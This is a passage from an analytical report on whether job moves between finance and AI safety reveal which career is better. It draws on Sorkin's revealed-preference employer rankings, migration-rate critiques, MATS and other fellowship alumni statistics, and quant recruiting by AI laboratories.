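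Employers' accounts partly support this complaint. Three organisations admitted that they struggle to judge credentials from outside the field. Five people involved in hiring described questions about candidates' values that actually tested familiarity with the community, such as which events they had attended and whether they knew its vocabulary. Safety organisations have good reason to want staff who care about their purpose, but someone who has spent 15 years in a hospital or a bank could care just as much and still do badly on these questions.

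Seven of the professionals no longer felt able to keep investing in the switch. One described "gates and keys and locks that you don't understand". Participants in transition programmes also said that a meaningful number of others in their cohorts had concluded the field was closed to them and redirected their careers. Some of those people had long experience in technology, entrepreneurship or financial operations. Leaders of organisations that help people enter AI safety had told others to consider a different direction.

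Some people gave up on applications without giving up on AI safety. Five professionals had turned to projects of their own, such as consultancies or paid services, and three more were considering it. People who gave up before getting any paid or grant-funded work would not appear in a count of people leaving AI safety, even if they had spent a year trying to get in.

The study cannot show how common these experiences are. Most of the professionals came forward in response to the researchers' earlier article about problems in AI safety hiring, which probably attracted people who had struggled. The researchers also did not separate those who had completed the switch from those still trying, so the seven cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. The second-hand reports about cohort members include no numbers. Rejected applicants rarely learn why they were turned down, so they may blame an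 employer's prejudice when another candidate was better.

### Whether employers are too cautious

Employers in the study had reasons for caution. One received 670 applications for a special-projects post. Some CVs matched the job description so closely that the recruiters doubted they were real, and one recruiter spoke to applicants who could not discuss the experience on their CVs. Another organisation found that people with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while a less obvious candidate did very well.

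Several organisations would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. Seven of the professionals thought this was too cautious, and some contrasted it with the large risks the field takes in grantmaking. A reader who had worked in financial and professional services said employers there accept bad hires as a normal part of business and worry more about leaving posts unfilled.

The disagreement depends on how much harm a bad hire does, how much an organisation loses while a post is empty, and how much further testing improves the choice. Suppose an organisation gains 100 units of value from a good hire, loses 100 from a bad one, and loses 4 for each month a post is empty. Four more months of tests would lose it 16 units. Each percentage point added to the chance of a good hire is worth 2 units, so the tests would have to raise that chance by at least eight points to justify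 the delay. If a bad hire lost the organisation only 20 units, they would have to raise it by more than 13.

Small organisations may well be right to worry about bad hires, since one person who needs constant supervision can take up much of a founder's week. But a long hiring process is hard to defend unless employers learn something new in the later stages. The MATS figures suggest that refining scores based on written applications adds little. A work trial can reveal more, and it gives an outsider with an unfamiliar CV a chance to show their ability, but it can exclude people who cannot take several days off work or travel to another country.

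Cautious hiring also harms the field more than it harms the employer. One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates in a round who looked ready for the next stage. An employer with one vacancy loses almost nothing by turning away 19 good people, but some of them may then give up on AI safety. Applications also take up candidates' time, at no loss to the employer. The researchers estimated that if 500 people each spent four hours on an application, filling one post would take 2,000 hours of applicants' time, and still 200 hours if only a tenth of them made a serious effort.

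Shared assessments could reduce that waste. One interviewee suggested copying the US government's former Presidential Management Fellowship, in which graduates of any subject took a single national assessment. Those who passed could apply to any federal agency and then had two paid years to find out whether the work suited them. AI safety has no central employer to require a common test, but its organisations could agree to share results from the tests they already run.

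## What job moves can and cannot reveal about two careers

A career changer who gets an offer still has to decide whether to take it. The trader takes the choices of able people who know both careers as evidence of which is better. Economists call this kind of inference, from what people choose to what they want, revealed preference.

A trader who takes a first job in AI safety has done only one of the two jobs, so the choice shows what they expect AI safety work to be like. A year later they have done both, and a decision to stay or go back is much better informed. But staying shows a preference only if they could go back. Someone whose old firm would not rehire them may stay in AI safety because they have no better option.

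### How Sorkin ranks employers

The economist Isaac Sorkin turned this reasoning into a method in *Ranking Firms Using Revealed Preference* (2017; final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2018). He used unemployment insurance records from 27 US states between 2000 and 2008, covering about 91 million people and 470,000 employers.

He starts with two employers, A and B, which are the same size and make the same number of offers to each other's workers. If more workers accept A's offers than B's, workers prefer A. If B also pays more, A must offer something else that workers value enough to make up for the lower pay.

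Workers also have private reasons for moving, such as a dislike of one manager. Sorkin therefore gives each employer a value, *v*, that all workers share, and adds a random term for each worker's private reasons. Under his assumptions, a worker choosing between A and B picks A with probability *v*<sub>A</sub> / (*v*<sub>A</sub> + *v*<sub>B</sub>). If 60 of 90 workers pick A, A's value is twice B's.

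This comparison breaks down with hundreds of thousands of employers. Many pairs exchange no workers, or exchange them in only one direction. The pairs can also contradict each other, with workers preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Sorkin's solution is to use one equation for each employer instead of one for each pair:

value of an employer = (sum of arrivals, each multiplied by the value of the employer they left) ÷ (number of departures)

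Suppose two employers each hire 20 people and lose 10. One hires from employers with a value of 3, and the other from employers with a value of 1. Their own values are 20 × 3 / 10 = 6 and 20 × 1 / 10 = 2. An employer's value is therefore higher when it attracts people from high-value employers and keeps its own staff. Since every value depends on the others, a computer starts with guesses and recalculates until the values stop changing.

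Google's PageRank algorithm ranks web pages in a similar way, counting a link for more if it comes from a highly ranked page. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) applies PageRank to moves between firms. But PageRank does not divide by a firm's own departures, so a firm can score well while losing many people. The score therefore measures how central a firm is in the job market rather than how much workers like it.

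### Correcting for size, offers and layoffs

A large employer loses more people than a small one even if workers like both equally, and it may also hire more. *Career Transitions and Trajectories* (2018), which ranked employers of people with computing PhDs, found that ranking by total moves heavily favoured large companies. An employer that makes many offers will also attract many people, whether or not it is a good place to work.

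Sorkin corrects for both by multiplying the value from the equation by the employer's size and dividing by the employer's share of all job offers. He knows each employer's size but has to estimate its offers. He estimates them mainly from where people without jobs get hired, assuming they receive offers from the same employers as people in work. He allows for some of them turning offers down.

Layoffs need a third correction, because a worker who could not stay has not revealed a preference by leaving. Sorkin uses growing employers to estimate how many people would normally leave, and treats any departures beyond that number at a shrinking employer as forced. If 10% would normally leave and a shrinking employer loses 25%, he gives each departure a 40% chance of being voluntary.

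Even after these corrections, we can learn very little from a single move. Only 57% of the direct moves between employers in Sorkin's data went to an employer with a higher estimated value, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. Workers' private reasons for moving varied about twice as much as the employer values they shared. Employers can be ranked only because millions of moves average those reasons out, and the trader had no data on that scale.

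A pay cut also doesn't prove that someone has moved to a better employer. About 43% of direct moves were to lower-paying employers, but in Sorkin's model only 40% of those were moves to an employer that workers value more. The rest were due to layoffs and private reasons. A trader who accepts lower pay to work on AI safety probably values something about the work, but other traders may not.

No public dataset for AI safety combines the moves, headcounts, offers and layoffs that Sorkin's method requires. Online profiles can supply some of the moves, but they rarely show which offers a person turned down or whether they chose to leave. When the Future of Humanity Institute closed, for example, its staff had to leave even if they would have preferred to stay.

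Sorkin's dataset would miss much of the AI safety field. It leaves out the self-employed and federal workers. He also dropped employers with fewer than about 15 workers a year, while the average organisation in the September 2025 headcount had about ten FTEs. Irpan's move from robotics to AI safety would not appear either, because he kept the same employer.

The method also requires moves in both directions. If nobody leaves an employer, the equation divides by zero and the employer's value is infinite. Sorkin therefore ranks only employers that both hire from and lose people to others in a connected group. The trader's observations include no known departures from AI safety, so the method would value it infinitely more than trading. These observations are too few to value either career.

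### What growth does to the count

Sorkin's corrections seem to prevent growing employers from looking better just because they are growing. In his estimates, growth and value had a slightly negative correlation, −0.10. A simple count of arrivals and departures does not correct for growth.

Suppose a share *h* of a field's workers leaves in a year, while the field grows by a share *g*. It has to replace everyone who left and also fill the new posts, so arrivals divided by departures is:

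(*g* + *h*) / *h*

With 10% leaving each year, the ratio is 3.5 if the field grows by 25% and 11 if it doubles.

| Growth in the year | 5% leave | 10% leave | 20% leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 6 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 40% | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| 100% | 21 | 11 | 6 |

A field that doubles while 20% of its workers leave has six arrivals for every departure, and so does a field that grows by 25% while 5% leave. Someone who saw only the moves could not tell the two fields apart, although workers in the first are four times as likely to leave.

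The ratio of arrivals to departures can be used to calculate an exit rate if the field's growth rate is known. Five arrivals for every departure would imply that 10% of people leave each year if AI safety is growing by 40% a year, but about 5% if it is growing by 21%. Both growth rates come from the same 2025 headcount, so even a perfect count of moves would leave the exit rate uncertain by about a factor of two.

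Growth in AI safety may be weak evidence of what people want. The field cannot grow unless people are willing to join, but willingness does not seem to be what limits it. MATS turns away most of its applicants, and the number of jobs depends largely on funders and laboratories. If Coefficient Giving more than doubles its spending, the number of people joining could rise sharply without the work becoming any more attractive.

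Growth also means that most people in the field have had little time to leave. If the field had 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, at least 64% of those in it in 2025 had joined within the previous three years. If people tended to leave after five or six years, few of them would have been there that long.

### What the size of the source does

Suppose in one year 0.1% of 100,000 finance workers move into AI safety, while 5% of 1,000 safety workers move to finance. AI safety gains 100 people and loses 50, even though a safety worker is 50 times as likely to move to finance as a finance worker is to move to safety.

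If people in both fields were equally likely to switch, there would be 100 arrivals from finance for every departure to it, so knowing nobody who left is unsurprising. If safety workers were ten times as likely to switch as finance workers, there would still be ten arrivals for every departure. A trader who knew of ten arrivals, and was equally likely to hear about either kind of move, should then expect to know of one departure and would have about a 37% chance of knowing of none.

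The source should include only people who could realistically move, and most finance workers could not get a technical safety job. If that group were 5,000 people at top trading firms, and people in both fields were equally likely to switch, there would be only five arrivals for every departure. Knowing of ten arrivals and no departures would then be stronger evidence, though even with equal chances the trader would expect to know of only two departures.

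Sorkin's correction for offers can show a preference for AI safety despite the 50-to-one difference. Suppose safety employers make 150 offers to finance workers, who accept 100, and finance employers make 150 offers to safety workers, who accept 50. Finance workers accept two-thirds of their offers and safety workers accept one-third, which makes AI safety twice as attractive in Sorkin's model. Safety workers still move more often, because 15% of them get an offer from finance in a year, compared with 0.15% of finance workers who get one from AI safety.

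If finance workers were as likely to get an offer from AI safety as safety workers are to get one from finance, safety employers would have to make about 5,100 offers to hire the same 100 people. AI safety would then be only a fiftieth as attractive as finance. A field of 1,000 people clearly doesn't make that many offers, but nobody has counted how many it does make, so the same 150 moves can support opposite conclusions about which career people prefer.

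People may also move mostly in one direction between two careers because the other direction is harder. *Skill-driven recommendations for job transition pathways* describes a model that predicts moves between occupations from their skills, educational requirements and other features. The model predicts that a move from finance manager to accounting clerk is more likely than the reverse, but few people would conclude from this that clerks have the better job.

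### Rogers's case against net migration rates

Demographers faced a similar problem when studying migration between regions. A net migration rate is a region's arrivals minus its departures, divided by its population. In a 1990 article, *Requiem for the Net Migrant*, the demographer Andrei Rogers argued against using such rates. Plane's *Requiem for the Fixed‐Transition‐Probability Migrant* restates the objection that the population in the denominator is not the population "at risk" of making the moves, since people who already live in a region cannot migrate into it.

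In the finance example, AI safety gains a net 50 people, which increases its workforce by 5% and reduces finance's by 0.05%. Neither percentage measures how likely a person is to change career.

Rogers showed that projections from net rates can differ greatly from projections that hold constant people's chances of moving in each direction. If AI safety in the example kept its net growth rate of 5%, it would have about 2,650 people after 20 years. If instead 0.1% of finance workers and 5% of safety workers kept switching each year, with nobody else joining or leaving, AI safety would have about 1,640. Growth would stop at around 1,980 people, with 99 arriving and 99 leaving each year, so the one-way pattern would disappear even though safety workers were no more likely to leave than before.

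Plane accepted the case against net rates but argued that it is also unrealistic to assume constant chances of moving, because people do not behave that way. The trader switched after an AI incident changed their view of the danger. If such incidents persuade more people to move, this year's rate will be a poor guide to next year's.

Rogers (1992) extended the criticism to the proportion of migrants who return. He preferred rates that divide the number of moves by the time people spent in a position to make them. For AI safety, someone who left after six months in the field would count as one departure and half a year of working time. A count of how many career changers have gone back does not distinguish that person from someone with ten years in the field. It will also be low whenever most career changers have only just arrived.

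### Why satisfied switchers are poor guides for people who stayed

Even accurate rates would describe people who differ in what they would gain from moving. In a 1951 article, the economist A. D. Roy imagined workers choosing between hunting and fishing. Williams (2015), in *Self-selection*, teaches this as the question of whether the people best suited to each occupation choose it. Workers do not choose at random, so a difference in pay between hunters and fishers partly reflects who chose each occupation.

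The same applies to satisfaction. Let *G* be what a person would gain by moving, with a negative value meaning a loss, and let *c* be the gain that would just offset the burdens of moving. If people can predict *G*, they move only when *G* is greater than *c*. The average gain among those who move must then be greater than *c*, whatever it would be for everyone else.

Suppose 10 of 100 traders would each gain 30 units from moving to AI safety, after costs, while the other 90 would each lose 20. Only the 10 move, and all of them are pleased. If all 100 had moved, they would have lost an average of 15 units each. The 90 who stayed would learn nothing about their own prospects from hearing that all 10 switchers were happy.

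People who leave AI safety because they expect to do better elsewhere should be pleased on average too. A survey of people who switched in either direction might therefore find that nearly everyone made the right choice, without showing that either career was better. Shai wished he had left neuroscience sooner, as we would expect of someone well suited to the move.

People cannot predict *G* perfectly, so some switchers will regret the move. But people seem to choose employers that suit them to some extent. *Human Capital in Context* (2026) scores how well workers and firms match, and compares the firm each worker joined with 999 firms picked at random. In 3.4% of moves, the firm the worker joined was among the ten best matches, compared with 1% expected by chance. The relationship is weak, partly because people also move for pay, location and family, and most of the 999 firms were not hiring.

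Some researchers limit their conclusions for this reason. *AI exposure, occupational mobility, and post-transition job quality in China* examines how workers fared after changing occupation, but treats its results as patterns among people who switched, not as estimates of how switching would affect others.

A better test would compare people who were equally keen to move, only some of whom got the chance. A fellowship could fill its last few places by lottery among applicants it rated about equally, then follow everyone in the lottery for five years. Comparing those who got places with those who didn't would show how a place affected borderline applicants. It would still be weak evidence about a trader who had never wanted to apply.

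### What weighting by talent would require

The best reason to focus on the most able people is that they probably have more choice. Taking a job at a trading firm or an AI safety organisation reveals much more about someone's preferences if they could have got a good job at either than if they had only one offer. A talent-adjusted flow might therefore partly avoid the problem of missing offers, provided the people it counts had both options.

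Weighting movers by ability requires a measure that works in both careers. Pay is a poor measure because many people accept less to work on AI safety. Reputation within the field is worse, because someone who left after a year had little time to earn one, while a newcomer arrives with a record from elsewhere. An observer who thinks AI safety is important may also see the decision to join as a sign of good judgment, which would make the comparison circular.

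Hiring adds another distortion. People who enter AI safety have passed a selection process that most applicants fail, so they would look impressive even if few able people wanted to join. Trading firms are also selective, so the safety workers they hire should be impressive too. But a talent-adjusted flow would also count people who left safety for easier jobs or for none, and they did not have to pass a similar selection process to leave.

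Weighting does not remove the effect of field size either. Suppose finance has 1,000 people of exceptional ability and AI safety has 100. If ten move from finance to AI safety and two move the other way, AI safety gains five times as many exceptional people as it loses. Yet an exceptional person in AI safety is twice as likely to switch (2% against 1%). A single year of data also shows little, because the numbers are so small. If 100 people each have a 2% chance of leaving in a given year, nobody leaves in about 13% of years.

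Sorkin used a method that needs no weights. He divided workers into two groups by the part of their pay that stays with them when they change employers, then estimated employers' values separately for each group. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.84, so higher- and lower-paid workers largely agreed about which employers were good.

The same approach would suit AI safety better than a single weighted total. Researchers could divide people into ability bands before looking at who moved, then report the chance of moving in each direction within each band. They would need to know how many people in each band stayed in finance or in AI safety, as well as how many moved, so even a long list of impressive people who switched would not be enough.

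### Whether moves can show social impact

Sorkin's estimates measure how much workers value an employer, not how much good the employer does. He estimates that jobs in education, public administration and the arts paid little relative to how much workers valued them, while jobs in mining and construction paid a lot relative to how much workers valued them. This is evidence that people enjoy working in the arts more than in mining, or at least mind the conditions less, but not that an additional artist would do more good than an additional miner.

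*The Pay and Non-Pay Content of Job Ads* (2024) extends Sorkin's approach by using wages to divide an employer's value to workers into pay and everything else. For AI safety, "everything else" would include a sense of purpose, interesting problems, friendly colleagues and life in San Francisco or London. If someone gives up half their salary to move into the field, the move doesn't show how much of that pay they gave up to reduce the risk from AI and how much for the other benefits.

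Job moves are evidence of impact only if people care enough about impact to change jobs over it and are reasonably good at judging it. The first condition probably holds for many career changers, who say they moved because of risk from AI. The second is harder to meet. A trader soon learns whether a trade made money, but a safety researcher may never learn whether a project reduced the chance of a catastrophe. As people spend longer in the job, they learn what the work is like much faster than they learn what it achieves.

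Many newcomers to AI safety don't form their judgments independently, because they read the same arguments, take similar courses and learn from the same mentors. If the same argument persuaded 100 people to move, their moves are much weaker evidence than if each had reached the conclusion alone. If Yudkowsky and Dickens are right that some safety research does harm, the people doing it could still be committed to it and want to stay.

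People can also leave the field because they care about impact. A safety researcher who learns that an equally good candidate would take their place might return to trading to fund a project that nobody else will support. Another might join the same trading firm after deciding that safety research was useless. Employment records would show the same move for both, so we couldn't tell from them which researcher still thought AI safety was important.

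## Records of where fellowship alumni work

Fellowships have the closest thing to retention data in AI safety, because they know who took part and can look up where those people work later.

MATS has the best-known figures. In January 2026 Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that 446 people had been through the fellowship and that 80% had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety. He thought that about 98% had work of some kind. He said the 80% included some independent researchers living on grants, so "permanent" was a loose description.

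If both percentages apply to all 446 MATS alumni, about 80 of them work outside AI safety. This is compatible with the trader knowing of nobody who had moved out of the field. The trader may never have met those 80 people, or may not have considered them extremely competent. Many of them may also never have had an AI safety job after the fellowship, in which case they left the field only if 12 weeks at MATS counts as joining it.

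### MATS's own figures

It is unclear which alumni the 80% describes. Kidd applied it to all alumni, as did MATS when it advertised the summer 2026 fellowship. In an earlier advertisement, MATS applied it only to alumni who had finished before 2025. The narrower version is more informative because three-quarters of fellows go straight into an extension of at least six months, and counting them as working in AI safety during that time shows only that MATS still supports them.

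MATS gave much more detail about a survey it ran in early to mid-2024. The survey covered alumni of the first four programmes, who had finished between about six months and two years earlier. Seventy-two of them (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control and 29% were doing alignment research independently. The total, 78%, is close to the figure Kidd gave later.

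More than a third of that 78% were therefore independent researchers, a category that does not show whether anyone was paying them. A person with a two-year grant and a person living on savings while looking for a job could both have chosen it, but only the first is doing AI safety work in the sense used here.

Some of the written answers came from people who are hard to count as either in or out of the field. One had been applying for AI safety jobs for years, found short-term grants too stressful, and had begun to doubt they would contribute much. Another had a postdoctoral job on an unrelated subject and thought about alignment in their spare time. A third said MATS had made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community and had slowed their involvement.

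One of the 72 respondents (1.4%) reported working on capabilities. MATS had originally published 7%, based on five people. It then removed two who had not finished the fellowship in time to belong in the survey and two who had replied late. Putting the late pair back would give three out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS thought this would be misleading because it had also left out other late replies. That is a fair objection, but one to three people are too few to conclude much from the rate.

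At least one of the three may still have been doing safety work. MATS quotes their descriptions of their jobs in a copy of the report on another forum. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of building a model. Another was at a start-up incubator, working on "AI safety-boosting startups", which many people would call safety work.

*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, a smaller follow-up, reports less encouraging results. Within five months of finishing, 61% of one group of fellows worked full-time on AI safety, 22% did some safety-related work, and 17% had not found employment. The percentages fit a group of 18, which would mean 11, four and three people. The placement rate rises from 61% to 83% if any safety-related work counts.

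Most of this group had hoped to join a frontier laboratory, but the retrospective found no clear case of anyone doing so. A third were doing independent research, 22% were taking PhDs, and 6%, probably one person, worked at a technical safety organisation. The share without work is far higher than the 2% implied by Kidd's figures, but the group is tiny and five months is a short time to find a job.

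The unsigned analyses of MATS selection also cover an alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, with 123 respondents. Their table of results for 106 respondents is hard to believe. It lists about 95% as working at AI safety organisations, while the summary below it gives 50 to 80% or more. It also lists about 81% as working at frontier laboratories, including all 18 people from the latest cohort, though many MATS alumni work at non-profits and government institutes. The table probably contains a coding error and is best ignored.

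If MATS invited all 446 alumni to take this voluntary survey, about 28% responded. At that response rate, even if every respondent worked in AI safety, the true share among all alumni could be anywhere from about 28% to 100%.

### Nine fellowships on LinkedIn

An analyst outside MATS looked people up on LinkedIn, which avoided the problem of unanswered surveys. The dataset has 647 profiles of current and former fellows from nine programmes. The analyst judged that about 80% were working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. That would make the average fellowship's share about the same as that of MATS.

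The agreement between the two figures is weaker evidence than it seems. A third of the profiles belong to MATS alumni, so the figures partly describe the same people. The dataset also includes current fellows, who are in AI safety because they are on a fellowship.

The analyst produced the 80% figure quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and personal judgement, rather than a formal definition of AI safety work, to decide who counted. The analyst called the result directional. When a reader was surprised by how high it was, the analyst pointed to the similar figure from MATS but agreed it would be surprising if all nine programmes kept people as well as MATS did.

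The analyst counted moves between fellowships more carefully. Of the 647 people, 139 did at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before, and 72 (11.1%) did one afterwards.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another before | Did another after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos Network | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
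| Apart Labs | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| PIBBS | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| Tarbell | 21 | 4.8% | 0% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 0% |

The analyst expected all nine programmes to lead directly to a job, and so thought the repeats looked inefficient. Some readers disagreed. One argued that a fellowship pays for a career change, and that some people need six months and others three. Another wondered whether people came back mainly for the money, in which case a grant might suit them better.

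The 80% also includes people who moved from one fellowship to another. Someone who finishes at ERA and starts at MATS counts as still in AI safety, though no employer has hired them yet. About one in five ERA alumni went on to another fellowship, compared with one in 14 from MATS, so the two programmes could have the same placement rate but quite different shares of alumni in jobs.

When asked how many alumni had gone to frontier laboratories, particularly to work on capabilities, the analyst estimated that 4.5% of the sample, around 30 people, worked at a frontier laboratory but not on its safety teams. Some of them may have been in policy, legal or sales jobs. The estimate also leaves out people who do capabilities work at smaller companies. If the analyst counted all 30 as working outside AI safety, they made up nearly a quarter of the alumni in that category.

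One defender of MATS argued that the fellowship would be worthwhile even if half its alumni went into capabilities work. In the defender's hypothetical example, 10,000 people work in capabilities and 1,000 in safety, so adding 500 to each would change the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. The argument works only if the ratio is what matters. If 500 more capabilities researchers bring dangerous systems forward by a year, 500 more safety researchers may not make up for the lost time.

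### How far the missing alumni could change the result

The LinkedIn dataset includes only people who mention their fellowship on their profile, which the analyst estimated to be between a third and a half of all alumni. Nobody has looked up the others, but the maximum effect they could have on the result is easy to calculate.

Let *s* be the share of alumni in the dataset, and *r* the share of those alumni who still work in AI safety. The share of all alumni still in the field is then between *sr*, if everyone missing from the dataset has left, and *sr* + (1 − *s*), if they have all stayed.

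If *r* is 80% and the dataset includes half of alumni, the true figure lies between 40% and 90%. If it includes only a third, the range is 27% to 93%. The table shows what the figure would be under different assumptions about the missing alumni.

| Missing alumni still in AI safety | True share if half are in the dataset | True share if a third are in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 27% |
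| 25% | 53% | 43% |
| 50% | 65% | 60% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 100% | 90% | 93% |

These limits depend on the analyst having classified everyone in the dataset correctly. The same calculation for the 2024 MATS survey, which had a 46% response rate, gives a range of 36% to 90%.

The extremes are very unlikely, but there is reason to think the true figure is below 80%. One reader noticed that the dataset had 218 MATS alumni, while MATS claimed 446. The reader suggested that some of the missing alumni had left AI safety and dropped MATS from their profiles because their new employers would not recognise it, and that others might be senior enough in the field to have removed it to avoid unsolicited messages. The reader expected the first group to be larger, which seems right, because a MATS fellowship helps someone who wants another safety job but means little to an employer outside the field,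 such as a bank.

If alumni who stay in AI safety are even modestly more likely to list the fellowship than those who leave, the dataset will noticeably overstate how many stay. For example, if 600 of 900 alumni still work in the field, and 60% of them list the fellowship compared with 30% of those who left, the dataset will have 360 people who stayed and 90 who left. It will cover half of all alumni and show 80% still in the field, when the true figure is 67%. If the dataset showed the same 80% but people who stayed were three times as likely to list the fellowship, the true figure would be 57%.

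Tracing a small random sample of the missing alumni would remove most of this uncertainty. The share of MATS alumni still working in AI safety could be anywhere from 39% to 90%. If someone picked 60 of the 228 missing MATS alumni at random, found all of them, and learned that 30 still worked in AI safety, that range would shrink to roughly 58% to 71%, allowing for sampling error.

MATS has the names of all its alumni, so it could easily check where they work, and it may already have done so. After the 2024 survey, MATS told a reader that it was researching where each of its alumni now worked, since the information is usually public. If the 80% figure for people who finished before 2025 comes from that research, it doesn't depend on who answers surveys or what they put on LinkedIn, and it deserves more weight than any other figure here. But Kidd attributed the figure only to "our latest statistics",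 so outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

### From placement to retention

Even a complete and accurate count would show only where alumni were on one date. This placement rate can stay the same while the number of people leaving varies widely.

Three hypothetical fellowships with 100 alumni each could all advertise a placement rate of 80% after two years, despite different numbers of departures. At the first, 80 people find AI safety jobs at once and none of them leave. At the second, 95 find safety jobs, but about 8% of those leave each year, so 15 have left for good after two years. At the third, 80 find safety jobs, 20 of them leave for ordinary software companies after six months, and all 20 return a year later.

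The second fellowship matters most for the trader's claim. It has a real exit rate, and if that rate stayed the same for ten years, more than half of the 95 would leave. Readers cannot tell it from the first fellowship using a single count, particularly when most alumni finished recently.

Comparing the 78% from 2024 with the later 80% doesn't give the exit rate either, because the two figures cover different groups of alumni and MATS may have collected them in different ways. Surveying the same people twice would give an exit rate for that group. For example, about 56 of the 72 respondents were doing alignment work in 2024. If 50 of those 56 were still doing it a year later, their exit rate would be about 11%.

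The published figures also don't show whether people went back to their old careers. The 2024 report gives respondents' highest degrees (40% had a bachelor's, 40% a master's and 20% a PhD) but not their jobs before the fellowship. The LinkedIn analysis doesn't give previous occupations either, though most of the profiles it used probably list them. Anyone with access to that dataset could check how many former software engineers had returned to software engineering.

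That check would be worth doing, because fellows don't represent people in established careers well. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that about 20% of MATS fellows have no bachelor's degree. Such a fellow usually has no earlier career to return to after leaving AI safety. Someone who gave up a senior job to join may be more committed than a student and so less likely to leave, but they also have a profession to return to and perhaps a former employer who would take them back. It is hard to guess which effect is larger.

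### What fellows would have done anyway

The fellowship may also contribute little to a high placement rate. MATS selects people who badly want to work on AI safety and have already shown some ability at it, and many of them would presumably have entered the field without the fellowship.

In 2024, MATS asked alumni what difference the fellowship had made. Of those who discussed a publication, 78% said it "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the fellowship. Among those who had got past a first interview for a job, only 8% said MATS had contributed nothing to their progress. These answers are guesses about what would have happened without MATS, and alumni who felt grateful to it were probably more likely to reply. One respondent said they would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, but was less than 70% confident that the change was for the better.

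Before those results came out, Kidd wrote that without programmes like MATS, junior researchers would apply for funding, move to a city with a research community, and hope that a mentor answered their emails. He also wrote that many of the people MATS rejected were very proficient and had no better options. If he is right, some fellows would have reached the field anyway, by a slower and less comfortable route, and others would have given up. He acknowledged that an independent analysis would be better than one by MATS itself.

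Short of a lottery for places, tracking applicants with and without offers for two years would give a rough estimate of what the fellowship adds. In summer 2026, 63 of the people whom mentors had ranked got no offer. If 80% of the people with offers and 55% of those 63 were in AI safety two years later, the fellowship would probably account for no more than about 25 percentage points of its placement rate. The real effect would be smaller if mentors had correctly ranked the stronger applicants higher.

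With only 63 people in one group, the estimate could easily be wrong by 12 points or more, so MATS would need to combine several cohorts. Some of the 63 would also get places on other fellowships, so the comparison would measure how much better MATS is than an applicant's next choice of programme. That is more useful to someone choosing between offers than to someone deciding whether to leave a trading firm.

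## Workforce data from trading firms and AI laboratories

AI laboratories recruit heavily among quants, who build the mathematical models that trading firms use. Journalists and data companies have followed this closely, so there is more evidence about moves between these two industries than about most other routes into AI. Nearly all of it concerns moves from finance to AI companies, whereas the trader's claim was about moves from finance to AI safety work. For example, a quant who joins OpenAI to make its models respond faster has moved to an AI company, but to do capabilities work.

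### The competition for quants

*Quants Earning Over $300,000 a Year Are Tempted by AI Startups* (Bloomberg Law, 2025; republished in full by Advisor Perspectives) reports that about 150 quants met Anthropic staff at a rooftop bar in New York in June 2025, where former hedge fund employees encouraged them to apply for jobs. Anthropic planned a similar evening in London, and OpenAI and the AI search company Perplexity were running their own recruiting campaigns. One recruiter estimated that requests from AI and software companies for people with quantitative finance backgrounds had risen by 40–50% in 12 to 18 months.

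Many quants have signed non-compete agreements that stop them from going straight to another trading firm. These agreements don't generally cover AI companies, and California, where most of the big AI companies are based, largely prohibits non-competes. A quant who wants to leave a trading firm may therefore find it easier to join an AI laboratory than a rival firm, whatever they think of AI.

AI laboratories restrict their own staff too. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind bars some researchers from joining competitors for six to 12 months while continuing to pay them. If DeepMind doesn't treat trading firms as competitors, these researchers have the same kind of reason to consider finance, because they could start there without waiting.

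Trading firms have tried to recruit researchers from AI laboratories. In May 2025 Iain Dunning, who oversees AI at the trading firm Hudson River Trading, appealed on X to researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic who were tired of "overhiring, the orgchart chaos, the lowered talent bar". Bloomberg reported the appeal but not how many researchers responded. Dunning's firm was also losing people at the time. eFinancialCareers' *Pleasant trading firm paying juniors $500k not immune to AI firms* names two developers who had left it for OpenAI that February and April.

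By October 2026 the trading firms were also spending more on researchers who had not yet chosen a career. The Business Times' *Quant firms are racing to fund PhDs, build labs* reports that one firm sponsors more than 70 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers and another funds 43 PhD students at British universities. Financial firms made up nearly half of the top-tier sponsors of that year's NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

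Much of the competition is for people like these, who have not yet worked in either industry. Hindustan Times' *The Million-Dollar Talent Wars for 20-Something Math Geniuses*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article from July 2026, quotes a Stanford graduate who chose a quant firm over AI laboratories in 2021, largely for the pay. He said most of his peers now choose companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Their choices give some indication of which industry graduates find more attractive, but counts of job moves would not include them, because a graduate who turns down Jane Street for Anthropic has not left finance.

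### What each side pays

Bloomberg reported base salaries of up to $300,000 for entry-level quants in 2025. AI companies could offer similar salaries, with shares in the company instead of a bonus. Noam Brown, a former quant who became a leading researcher at OpenAI, said that recruits no longer needed to take a pay cut.

The figures for 2026 are higher, partly because they include bonuses. The Wall Street Journal reported that the usual first-year package at top trading firms was $350,000 to $500,000, with some new recruits getting more than $1 million. The Business Times reported $450,000 to $650,000 for people with PhDs in machine learning and related subjects. On the Journal's figures, a recent recruit who took the six to twelve months away that the trader recommended would give up $175,000 to $500,000 before tax, well above the amount implied by 80,000 Hours' older estimate of starting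 pay.

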